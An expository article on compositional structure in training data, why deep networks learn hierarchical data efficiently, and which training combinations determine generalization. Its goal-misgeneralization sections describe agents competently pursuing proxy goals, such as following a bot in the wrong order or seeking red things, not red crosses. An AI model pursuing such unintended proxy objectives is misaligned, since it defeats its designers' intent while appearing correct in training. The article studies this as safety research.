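# Compositional structure in training data and how learned objectives generalize to new situations

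## What do "compositional" and "learned objective" mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network does well on a collection of examples. Much training data has compositional structure, meaning that a modest number of parts recur in many arrangements, as words do in sentences and objects do in photographs. Deep networks can use this structure to learn from far fewer examples than they would otherwise need. Engineers also train AI systems to pursue some goals and avoid others, and for safety they want to know in advance whether the systems will keep to those goals in situations that training did not include. If goals also have parts, the theory of compositional learning might help predict when systems will keep to them.

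Evaluating that hope requires distinguishing three claims: that a network learns efficiently, that it can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and that it pursues the intended goal when it encounters those combinations. Evidence for one claim is not by itself evidence for the others.

### Parts, combinations and coverage

In a small example world, every object has one of four colours (red, blue, black or green) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus sign or ring). Each colour or shape is a *component*, a reusable part, and a particular set of components occurring together, such as a red cross, is a *combination*. These eight components yield sixteen combinations. Adding four sizes and four textures doubles the number of components to sixteen but raises the number of combinations to 256. More generally, choosing K components from a stock of M produces on the order of M^K possible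 tasks, which soon become too many for any training set to cover (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*). In their framework, a component can also be a reward rather than a visible property, and a combination can be the behaviour that best serves several rewards at once.

Calling something "compositional" means little until someone names the parts. The textbook principle is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that this principle alone excludes nothing, because one could treat every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Redhardt, Akram and Schug rule this out by requiring that the length of the shortest program that turns components into tasks grow more slowly than exponentially as K rises. A rule such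 as "draw the shape, then fill it with the colour" meets this condition, while a table with a separate entry for every combination does not.

In *hierarchical composition*, parts consist of smaller parts over several levels. A sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. In 14 − (2 + 3), the expression in brackets has its own parts and is also part of the larger expression. The coloured objects can nest in the same way, as when a red cross is inside a blue ring and that pair is to the left of a black diamond.

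*Coverage*, also called the support of the training distribution, means which components and combinations appear in training. Suppose a network learns to name objects from eight of the sixteen: red crosses and red diamonds, blue diamonds and blue pluses, black pluses and black rings, green rings and green crosses. Every colour and every shape appears twice, but the other eight pairings, such as red rings and blue crosses, never appear. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes *compositional generalization* as correct behaviour on novel combinations of familiar components, which here are the eight missing pairings. Its everyday example is a pink elephant, which anyone who knows pink things and elephants can imagine at once.

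This is a harder test than the usual one in machine learning, which draws new examples from the same source as the training data. A red ring is *out of distribution*, meaning it comes from a different source, so good training performance does not guarantee a good result. The training data must include every component, but for some tasks that is not enough, because it also matters which components appear together.

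### Three kinds of novelty

A red ring is new only as a combination of familiar parts. An input can also be new because it is longer or deeper than anything in training, like a scene with five nested objects for a network trained on scenes with two. Or it can contain a part that did not appear in training, such as the color purple or a star shape.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues test separately whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways and whether it can handle sentences longer than any in training. The first ability lets someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" understand "brown cat". Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, illustrate the difference with a network that learns to multiply pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs all come from a diamond-shaped region inside the unit square, so each number occurs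 in some pair, but no pair comes from the corners of the square. Pairs from the corners test new combinations, and lists of three or more numbers test length. Ahuja and Mansouri prove that limited-capacity versions of several standard architectures gain both abilities if the training data is diverse enough. For broader classes of models, their theorems cover only length. A theory can therefore guarantee one kind of generalization and imply nothing about another, and the phrase "generalizes out of distribution" is too vague to distinguish them.

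Parts that never appeared in training are the hardest to generalize to. People learn vocabulary item by item, and knowing the word "cat" doesn't help them understand "deciduous conifer". When Redhardt, Akram and Schug left a component out of every training task, their networks generally failed on tasks that needed it. A network shown a purple star will still produce some output, but a theory about recombining known parts doesn't predict which one.

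Some new combinations are harder than others. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) revives Robert Hadley's 1994 distinction between a familiar word in a grammatical position it has occupied before and the same word in a position it has never occupied. Similarly, a network might be trained on crosses only as inner objects and then tested on a cross that encloses a ring. A network that succeeds when each part keeps a familiar role may still fail when a part takes a new one.

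### Structure in the data, in the representation and in the rule

Compositional structure can be present in the training data, in the network's internal representation, or in the rule the network follows. The internal representation is the pattern of activity between input and output. The rule is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including inputs that were not in the training data. Training on compositional data doesn't guarantee that a network will form a compositional representation, and even a network that forms one may not follow a compositional rule.

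*From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. A speaker could master the language by learning the twenty word meanings and a way of combining them, or by memorizing what each sentence means. Both kinds of speaker would understand all hundred sentences, so Evans proposed telling them apart by introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it in others.

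Large language models seem to work in both ways. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave two-step tasks to a small version of Llama 3. When they asked for the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, they could read the English opposite from the model's internal activity before the Spanish word appeared. When they asked for the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the model got the year right. Across tasks, the visibility of the middle step was only weakly related to accuracy. Their main tool reads internal activity through the model's own vocabulary, so it could miss a director encoded in some other form, though a second decoding method gave similar results.

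Correct output is therefore weak evidence that a network's internal representations are well organized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that draws a symmetrical skull but, after conventional training, usually computes the two halves through separate, uncorrelated pathways. One reason, according to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), is that few of the representations that solve a given problem keep independent factors separate and represent each regularity once. Rarity alone does not determine what training will find, since training does not pick solutions at random, but the paper holds that most current methods tend to find poorly organized representations.

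A network can also fail to learn the rule for combining components even when it receives them already separated. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks a horizontal and a vertical position, encoded separately, and trained them to draw a bright spot there. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical position but left out a block of pairings in the middle of the image. When asked for a spot inside that block, the networks typically drew several, overlaying memorized images that shared one coordinate with the request. Their later layers had mixed the two positions together. Networks did much better when their design or training data forced them to keep the two positions separate all the way to the output image.

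Redhardt, Akram and Schug found something similar. Even when they supplied the components in the plainest possible form, networks that failed on new combinations had lost that information in their deeper layers. They did prove, however, that if a model handles nearly all combinations correctly, and the tasks differ enough in their outputs, the components must be recoverable. Symbolic machines can have the same gap as neural networks. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa with showing that even a machine with separate symbols for "John", "Mary" and "loves" need not behave systematically.

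A long dispute lies behind these distinctions. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and that symbolic systems explain this by default while neural networks do not. Russin, Williams and colleagues judge that modern networks have plausibly matched the behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) reply in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that matching the behaviour would not explain it, and that a prominent network said to meet the challenge fails on rules only slightly outside its training data.

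### From rules to goals

The *training objective* is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions, this is the total reward. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what the trained system acts to achieve, which may differ from the training objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal internally. By that standard, several goals can fit the same behaviour.

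*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues define it by three requirements: the training feedback was correct, the system can still do the intended task in the new situation, and its behaviour there fits a different goal.

One of their agents earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past obstacles and accumulated penalties that it could observe. This was a failure of goal, and it left the agent with less reward than standing still would have. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability.

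The coloured objects show how gaps in coverage can cause such a failure. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching red crosses in a maze. The only other objects in its training mazes are blue diamonds, black pluses and green rings, which are worth nothing. All eight components appear, but red and cross appear only together. An agent that values red things, one that values crosses and one that values only red crosses would therefore all follow the same path and collect the same reward in these mazes.

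| Object | Agent values red things | Agent values crosses | Agent values only red crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (in training) | goes to it | goes to it | goes to it |
| Blue diamond (in training) | ignores it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Red ring (new) | goes to it | ignores it | ignores it |
| Blue cross (new) | ignores it | goes to it | ignores it |

A little algebra shows why more practice in the same mazes would not help. Let the agent's score for an object be

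score = a·[red] + b·[cross] + c·[red and cross],

where each bracket equals 1 if the description is true of the object and 0 otherwise. A red cross scores a + b + c, and every other object in training scores 0. Training can push the sum up, but it puts no constraint on how the sum divides. The three agents in the table put all the weight on a, on b or on c, and any mixture would fit as well. A red ring scores a and a blue cross scores b, so those two new combinations reveal the division. Larger mazes would not, and neither would a purple star, which scores 0 however the weight divides.

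Which of these agents has gone wrong depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted only red crosses, an agent that heads for red rings has misgeneralized. If the designer wanted crosses of any colour but happened to supply only red ones, the agent that walks past a blue cross has failed, even though every reward it received was correct. Compositional skill does not prevent misgeneralization. An agent that values red things pursues the wrong objects because it treats colour as a separable part and correctly applies it to objects it has never met.

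Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, built mazes very similar to these. They trained each agent to reach one kind of object at a time, with an objective that did not constrain how it would choose between two. They then placed the agent in mazes with two objects, often in colours or shapes it had not been trained to seek, and recorded over a hundred runs which one it reached first.

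## Why can deep networks learn hierarchical data from few examples?

An agent cannot prefer red things to crosses until it has learned to distinguish colours and shapes, often from pixels alone. Theorists have made more progress on this step than on any later one. Their explanation is that the data has a hidden hierarchy of parts and that partial clues reveal those parts, so a deep network can recover them from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

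### The curse of dimensionality

The *dimension* of an input is the number of values needed to describe it. If all we know about a rule is that similar inputs have similar outputs, a network needs a training example near every possible input to learn it. When the input is a single number between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced examples can leave no point more than 0.05 away from one of them. With the same spacing, inputs made of two numbers require 10^2 examples, and inputs made of eight require 10^8. Researchers call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

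Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, apply the argument to ImageNet, a standard collection of about ten million labelled photographs. The photographs have an effective dimension of about 50, by an earlier estimate. At that dimension, learning a rule with no special structure would take more than 10^20 examples. Networks learn to label the photographs from far fewer, so the rule they learn must have a lot of structure.

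### What depth adds

One answer came from counting the units that different networks need. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compared a shallow network, which has a single layer of units between input and output, with a deep one, which has several. They considered functions structured as a binary tree. With eight inputs, such a function is built from seven smaller functions that each take two values. Four take the inputs in pairs, two take those four results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two.

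A deep network with the same layout can give each of the seven its own small group of units, and each group faces a two-dimensional problem. A shallow network cannot use the layout. As far as it is concerned, the target is just some function of eight variables. Let d be the number of inputs, ε the error we are willing to accept, and r the smoothness of the functions (roughly, how many times one can differentiate them). The number of units is then on the order of

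shallow: ε^(-d/r)

deep: (d − 1)·ε^(-2/r)

The number of units needed grows exponentially with the dimension d for the shallow network, but only linearly for the deep one. With d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10^8 units and the deep one about 7 × 100 = 700, ignoring constant factors. With d = 16, the shallow network needs about 10^16 units and the deep one about 1,500. The deep network's structure doesn't have to match the tree exactly, but the tree must fit within it.

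Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* that practically all real tasks have such a layout. They call a function of d inputs *compositionally sparse* if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on at most a small, constant number of variables, and whose number grows no faster than a polynomial in d. They prove a conjecture of Poggio and Fraser (2024) that every function that can be computed efficiently, meaning in a number of steps at most polynomial in d, is compositionally sparse.

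The proof uses the fact that any efficient computation can be written as a circuit of polynomially many logic gates. Each gate reads only a few bits, so the gates are the simple functions that the definition requires. A deep network of reasonable size can therefore approximate anything that a computer can compute in reasonable time.

This is a strong result about what networks can represent, but the property is too common to distinguish tasks that networks learn easily from tasks that they never learn. The theorem also does not involve training examples.

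### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues invented a family of artificial tasks, the *Random Hierarchy Model*. Each input is a string of symbols, and the network has to learn which of several classes the string belongs to.

A program generates each string from the top down. It starts with one of n_c classes and picks one of that class's m *production rules* at random. The rule replaces the class with s high-level features. In a picture, these might be a background, a face and a body. The program then replaces each feature with s smaller ones in the same way, using one of that feature's own m rules, so a face might become eyes, ears and a nose. After L rounds of replacement, the string has d = s^L symbols. The network receives this final string and its class label, but not the features in between.

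The m groups that can replace the same feature are *synonyms*, because swapping one for another leaves the class unchanged. The researchers draw the rules at random for each task and then keep them fixed. They also let each group of symbols stand for only one feature, so every string has exactly one class.

A very small instance shows how the model works. Take two classes, three hidden features (X, Y and Z) and three visible symbols (a, b and c), with L = 2, s = 2 and m = 3. Suppose the random draw produced these rules:

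- class 1 → XY, XZ or ZY
- class 2 → XX, YZ or ZX
- X → ab, ca or bb
- Y → ba, cc or ac
- Z → aa, bc or cb

To make a string of class 1, the program might pick XZ, then ca for X and bc for Z, which gives cabc. Each class has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strings, so there are 54 in all.

A learner that sees only strings and classes can still discover X, Y and Z by counting. X comes first in two of the three rules for class 1 and in one of the three for class 2. If the classes are equally common, two thirds of the strings that begin with an X belong to class 1, whether the X appears as ab, ca or bb.

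| First two symbols | Hidden feature | Share of these strings in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ab, ca or bb | X | 2/3 |
| aa, bc or cb | Z | 1/2 |
| ba, cc or ac | Y | 0 |

Pairs with the same share are synonyms. Once the learner has grouped them, it can rewrite cabc as XZ and look up the class in a list of six entries instead of a full table of 54. In a deeper task, it can repeat the procedure on the rewritten strings, and each round shortens them by a factor of s.

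### Why n_c·m^L examples are enough

Counting works only when the training set is large enough for real differences between groups to stand out from sampling noise. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the size of both the differences and the noise.

For one class and one position at the bottom of the tree, there are m^L ways to choose rules on the path from the class down to that position. These choices end in one of m·v possible groups, where v is the number of different features at each level, so each group arises in about m^L/(m·v) ways. Because the rules are random, some groups arise in more ways than others. The signal is the relative size of these differences, which is about one divided by the square root of m^L/(m·v).

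Now take a training set of P examples. About P/(n_c·m·v) of them belong to a given class and show a given group at the position in question. The chance error in such a count, relative to its size, is again about one divided by the square root. Signal and noise are equal when

P/(n_c·m·v) = m^L/(m·v), which gives P = n_c·m^L.

The number of features v cancels. The argument treats the rule choices as independent, which is not quite true, but a fuller calculation gives the same formula.

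With n_c = m = 8, L = 3 and s = 2, the formula gives 8 × 8^3 = 4,096 examples. The number of possible strings is n_c·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which is 8 × 8^7, or about 16.8 million, so the network can learn the task after seeing one string in 4,096. The exponent in the number of strings is 7 because generating a string takes seven rule choices (one for the class, two for its features and four for those features' own features), and each choice multiplies the number of possible strings by eight. The number of examples needed has an exponent of only 3 because a clue about the class passes through just the three choices on a single path from top to bottom.

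A training set of 4,096 examples is right at the threshold. If v is also 8, it contains only about eight examples of each pair per class at a given position, and signal and noise are both around 35 per cent.

Experiments closely matched the formula. Deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position, went from poor to nearly perfect performance at around n_c·m^L examples, for many values of n_c, m and L. Deep networks without shared filters gave similar results, while networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. Depth alone was not enough, however. Deep networks trained in the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move and the network forms no new features, were again subject to the curse of dimensionality, even though their layout matched the hierarchy.

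Cagnetta and colleagues also looked for the grouping inside the networks. They swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activity changed. The layers stopped reacting to the swaps at the same training-set size at which the networks learned the task. Swapping the lowest-level synonyms left activity unchanged from the second layer on, and swapping synonyms one level higher left it unchanged from the third layer on. So these networks seem to build the hierarchy internally. The Llama experiments of Khandelwal and Pavlick showed that one cannot infer this from correct answers alone.

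The most informative experiment used rules under which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. The strings are still hierarchical, and a short program could still classify them. But counting no longer helps, since every pair of symbols would have the same entry in the table above. Deep networks trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings still did little better than guessing, especially when v was above 2. The efficiency therefore comes from hierarchy together with partial clues, without which the hierarchy doesn't help the network.

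Deep networks can also escape the curse of dimensionality without three properties that rival explanations rely on: data that lies near a low-dimensional surface, a correct output that varies smoothly with the input, and an output that depends on only a few directions in the input space. In some settings, the Random Hierarchy Model generates every possible string, changing one symbol can change the class, and the class depends on all the symbols, yet deep networks still learn it efficiently. The three properties may still help with photographs, and Danhofer and colleagues consider it possible that a full explanation needs both low-dimensional surfaces and composition.

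Cagnetta and colleagues apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. This gives between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The match is weak evidence that the formula applies to real data, because nobody has measured the number of synonyms or levels in photographs, and a range this wide was likely to include the right answer.

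### From experiments to a proof

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) later proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from roughly m^L examples, in a number of training steps that is also polynomial. More precisely, the bound is m^((1+o(1))L), where the o(1) term vanishes as the task grows.

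Their network learns one layer at a time from the bottom up. The lowest layer is trained to predict the class from the first group of symbols alone. It cannot do this accurately, but its best prediction is a list of class probabilities, like the shares in the table, and synonyms get the same list. The next layer receives these lists in place of the hidden features, which would be the ideal input. It groups the lists and predicts the class from a larger part of the string. The network never recovers X, Y and Z themselves, but the lists can substitute for them because they differ whenever the features differ. Most of the technical work is showing that small errors in the lists do not grow from layer to layer.

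The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The designer knows s, and can therefore lay out the network to match the tree.
- No group of symbols is ambiguous, and every feature has exactly m rules.
- No permitted group is too rare at the first position.
- Groups that are not synonyms have clearly different class probabilities. The required gap shrinks by a factor of √m with each step away from the class.

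Ren and colleagues show that the last condition, which formalizes the partial clues, holds with high probability for rules drawn at random, at least when m, s and v grow slowly with the length of the string. However, engineers normally train all the layers of a network together and do not know the shape of the hierarchy in advance. Ren and colleagues leave the case of an unknown hierarchy as an open problem. They also prove only half of what Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured. The other half, that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, still rests on experiments and a heuristic argument.

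Ren and colleagues suggest that training layer by layer will work beyond this model whenever the final output correlates with the lower-level parts, each layer can learn from that correlation without fitting things that belong to higher levels, and what it learns is good enough for the next layer to reuse. They present these conditions as sufficient but don't claim they are necessary. They also apply the same approach to a second, quite different family of functions.

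### Blank space and missing labels

Unlike these strings, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the ear moves by a few pixels. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added this tolerance to the model by surrounding each informative feature with s_0 blank ones and letting it appear anywhere among them. Convolutional networks then needed a number of examples roughly proportional to (s_0 + 1)^2·n_c·m^L. For networks that have to learn separate filters for every position, the factor (s_0 + 1)^2 became (s_0 + 1)^L.

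In the worked case above, adding one blank per feature lengthens the string from 8 positions to 64 but only quadruples the number of examples a convolutional network needs. The networks learned to ignore small shifts and synonyms at the same training-set size. That would explain the earlier observation that, on real photographs, the networks that react least to small distortions also make the fewest errors.

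Much of modern AI learns without class labels. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained *diffusion models* on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. These networks learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, and they create new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Without labels, the network has to use the rest of the string to identify synonyms. It can do this because synonyms occur in the same surroundings, just as "cat" and "dog" tend to have similar neighbours.

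Clues from distant surroundings are weaker. Favero and colleagues calculate that learning the rules at level ℓ takes on the order of m^(ℓ+1) examples, so each further level multiplies the requirement by m. Their experiments matched this prediction. Networks trained on few examples produced strings that followed only the lowest-level rules, and with more examples the strings followed the higher-level rules too. In the classification experiments, by contrast, the networks learned all levels at about the same point.

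The total number of examples is still tiny compared with the number of valid strings. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that 20,000 examples were enough for a diffusion model to generalize on a task with L = 4, s = 2, m = 4 and v = 6. That task has about 6.44 billion valid strings, so the model saw about one in 320,000 of them.

Favero and colleagues then looked for the same progression in natural data. They trained a diffusion model on web text and sampled from it during training. After 10^8 tokens (words or pieces of words), its output was a jumble. After 10^9, neighbouring words fit together plausibly but sentences did not stay coherent, and after 10^10 the coherent stretches were longer. A model trained on ImageNet produced textures first, then object-like fragments, then whole scenes. These tests confirm the order in which structure appears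 but not the formula, because nobody knows the value of m for English and other theories might also predict that local patterns come first.

### Do real networks build parts from parts?

The best evidence that deep networks build complex features from simpler ones comes from tracing the connections inside trained networks. Olah and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Units in its early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones to curves, then to eyes, wheels or windows. A unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its strongest inputs from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars gets input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies, and responds when these are in the right arrangement. Olah and colleagues call such pathways *circuits*. Many circuits share parts, so an edge detector that helps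 to find wheels also helps to find faces.

Language models can show something similar. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and could trace its computation through an internal representation of Texas to the answer "Austin". However, a model does not always take the intermediate step in a form that researchers can detect, as with the missing film directors in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study.

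*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) generalizes findings like these into the hypothesis that deep learning succeeds because training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution that combines small steps, each with only a few inputs, which is close to the definition of compositional sparsity. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out. Networks are instead usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Furman proposes that this process reaches a similar result, though it works completely differently.

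Besides circuits and the theorems about depth, Furman cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained the same image network once on correct labels and once on random ones. The network fitted both sets almost perfectly but generalized only from the correct labels. Its capacity was the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference. A preference for short programs in training would explain it, because a short program can produce the correct labels, while only a long table can reproduce the random ones. Furman also mentions that networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, and that small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes switch from memorizing to a general method, an effect called grokking.

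Furman published the hypothesis in January 2026 on the forum LessWrong, where several commenters objected. One recalled an experiment in which a network had to report whether an odd number of k simple judgements about images were true. Training stalled at about k = 4. When the network also received the answers to the individual judgements, it reached about k = 20. The short program exists in both cases, but gradient descent does not find it without help. Furman agreed and added a harder case, the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. A network can easily implement one of these functions, but if ordinary training could find it from examples, the same procedure would break the encryption that relies on it.

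Another commenter thought that Furman should speak of simple functions, since how well a network generalizes depends only on the function it computes. Furman replied that a network's internals matter for learning. Gradient descent acts on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. The same commenter pointed out that architecture and training data affect how well networks generalize. If a universal preference for simplicity fully explained generalization, these choices should matter less than they do.

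A third, who had a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, at first saw little in the hypothesis beyond the truism that programs are complicated curves and learning is curve-fitting. After Furman explained it, they made nearly the opposite complaint, that surely everybody already believed this.

The objections about parity and pseudorandom functions are the strongest, because they show that training may fail to find a program even when it is simple and compositional. Furman also concedes that clean, complete accounts of how a network works, like the best ones from InceptionV1, are very rare, and that there is no accepted definition of the program that a given set of weights implements. Because weights vary continuously, one program can change into another with no clear boundary between them. Without a definition, the claim that training prefers simple programs is hard to test, and even harder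 to use for predicting which program a particular training run will produce.

### What efficient learning leaves open

These results justify less optimism about learned objectives than they might seem to. The theorem about depth shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Danhofer and colleagues state that if one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, no efficient method can learn every compositionally sparse function from inputs and outputs alone.

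Deep networks seem to learn hierarchical data from few examples when getting a small part of the task right already lowers the error. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 and the target is a long product such as x1·x2·x3·…·xk. No smaller set of these inputs helps predict the answer, so gradient descent struggles. If the target is instead x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 and so on, learning each term helps the network learn the next. Abbe and colleagues (2021) proved that suitable deep networks can learn such "staircase" functions efficiently. Trainers can also supply the intermediate steps when a task lacks them. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function becomes learnable when there are training examples for each of its simple parts, and they suspect that language models benefit from worked solutions for this reason.

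The sample counts also assume that test strings come from the same source as the training strings. Nearly every test string is new, so success shows that a network can recombine parts it has seen. But random sampling makes this easy. In the worked case, 4,096 random examples include each production rule about 64 times at every position where it can occur, and no pairing of rules is systematically absent. The coloured-object mazes lacked this variety, since red and cross appeared only together. If someone removed every string that begins with a particular pair from the training data, we could no longer use the formula n_c·m^L to predict how the network would treat such strings, because that depends on which combinations are missing and the formula only counts examples.

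Compositional sparsity does not distinguish between candidate goals. "Go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to red crosses" each depend on only one or two features of an object, so all three meet the definition. Most of the faulty proxies that worry safety researchers would meet it too, because a proxy is usually something simple that a computer can check. The clues that make learning efficient can't separate these goals either, since red and cross predict reward equally well in the training mazes.

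Danhofer and colleagues list a related unsolved problem. Many functions can be broken into simple parts in more than one way, and nobody yet knows which way a network will find, or whether its trainers could control the choice. All of these decompositions compute the same function, so the network behaves the same way whichever one it finds. The three goals in the maze, however, produce the same behaviour only on the objects the designer included.

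## Which combinations must training cover?

A network that was never trained on a red ring can still be guaranteed to handle one correctly if the objects it was trained on leave only one possible answer. Whether they do depends on which combinations appear in training and on how the parts can combine. In the simplest case, a few sums are enough to determine whether they do.

### Eight cells out of sixteen

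Suppose every coloured object has a score that follows an *additive rule*, meaning that the score is one value for the colour plus one value for the shape. Red is worth 5, blue 2, black 4 and green 1. A cross is worth 3, a diamond 0, a plus 6 and a ring 2. The learner knows that the rule is additive but doesn't know these values. It sees only the totals for eight objects:

| | Cross | Diamond | Plus | Ring |
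|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 5 | ? | ? |
| Blue | ? | 2 | 8 | ? |
| Black | ? | ? | 10 | 6 |
| Green | 4 | ? | ? | 3 |

To score a red ring, the learner can compare objects that share a part. A red cross scores 4 more than a green cross, so red is worth 4 more than green. A green ring scores 3, so a red ring must score 7. Going the other way round the table gives the same answer, since 5 − 2 + 8 − 10 + 6 = 7. The same method fills all eight gaps.

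The learner cannot determine the score for red alone, because adding 1 to every colour score and subtracting 1 from every shape score leaves all the totals unchanged. This leaves only seven unknown quantities, so the eighth total serves as a check on the rule. If the scores are additive, alternately adding and subtracting the totals around the loop must give zero: 8 − 5 + 2 − 8 + 10 − 6 + 3 − 4 = 0.

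Now suppose the eight training objects are instead crosses and diamonds in red and blue, and pluses and rings in black and green. Every colour and every shape still appears twice. But raising the values of red and blue by any amount t, and lowering the values of crosses and diamonds by t, leaves every total in training unchanged.

| | Cross | Diamond | Plus | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 5 | 11 + t | 7 + t |
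| Blue | 5 | 2 | 8 + t | 4 + t |
| Black | 7 − t | 4 − t | 10 | 6 |
| Green | 4 − t | 1 − t | 7 | 3 |

All eight missing scores depend on t, which even a million more examples of the same eight objects would not reveal. Adding one example of a red ring would determine t and, with it, the other seven missing scores.

If we draw a line between each colour and each shape that occur together in training, the lines join all eight components into one piece in the first table but form two separate pieces in the second. Training has *connected coverage* when there is only one piece, so that no smaller group of components appears only with its own members. With an additive rule for two attributes, the number of free offsets like t is the number of pieces minus one. In the mazes of the first section, each colour appeared with only one shape, which makes four pieces and three free offsets. One of these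 offsets determines how the credit for a red cross divides between red and cross.

How training examples connect the parts matters more here than how often each part appears. Suppose training includes all the red objects and all the crosses, seven objects in total. Blue appears only once, but the learner can still work out a blue ring's score by adding the scores of the blue cross and the red ring, then subtracting the score of the red cross, which gives 5 + 7 − 8 = 4.

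All of this depends on the additive rule. If red rings carried a special bonus, a learner could not detect it from the other fifteen objects. A learner that allows any rule can assign any value to an unseen combination. Coverage determines the values of unseen combinations only together with some restriction on how parts combine, and the theorems on this subject differ mainly in that restriction.

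### When the designer knows how parts combine

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied images of two small figures, or sprites, one of which can partly hide the other. Each sprite has a horizontal and a vertical position, a shape, a size and a colour. One function draws each sprite, and a composition function C then overlays the two drawings:

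image = C(φ1(sprite 1), φ2(sprite 2)).

The network receives the properties of both sprites and has to produce the image. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network which fits the training data perfectly will also draw every new combination correctly, under these conditions:

- The network has the true function C built in and has to learn only φ1 and φ2. All the functions are smooth enough.
- Every configuration of each sprite occurs somewhere in training.
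- For each configuration of one sprite, the other varies enough that every part of the first affects the image in at least one example.
- The network's drawings of the separate sprites are correct for at least one training example.

The proof is easiest to follow when C adds the two drawings. If sprite 1 moves slightly while sprite 2 stays still, the whole change in the image comes from φ1. The training data therefore determines how φ1 changes at every point, and adding up those changes from a known starting point recovers φ1. The starting point removes an unknown offset, like t in the grid. Positions and sizes vary continuously, so small steps can link one value to the next. When colours are separate labels, no small steps connect "red" to "black", so they have to be linked through shared shapes instead.

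The third condition excludes cases in which a component is present but has no visible effect. If a foreground sprite always covers the same corner of a background sprite, the network can't learn what that corner looks like. In another experiment, Wiedemer and colleagues varied the rotation, colour and blur of a single square. Heavy blur makes a square look round. When different rotations appeared in training only with heavy blur, the network did not learn to rotate the square, even though the training data included every angle.

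The main experiment compared an ordinary network with one of about the same size that had C built in. Wiedemer and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect images, 0 for always producing the average image, and negative for anything worse.

| Training images | Network | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
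| One sprite varies, the other keeps a standard form | ordinary | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| One sprite varies, the other keeps a standard form | C built in | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The same, with some positions missing | C built in | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Only pairs of very similar sprites | C built in | 0.87 | 0.59 |

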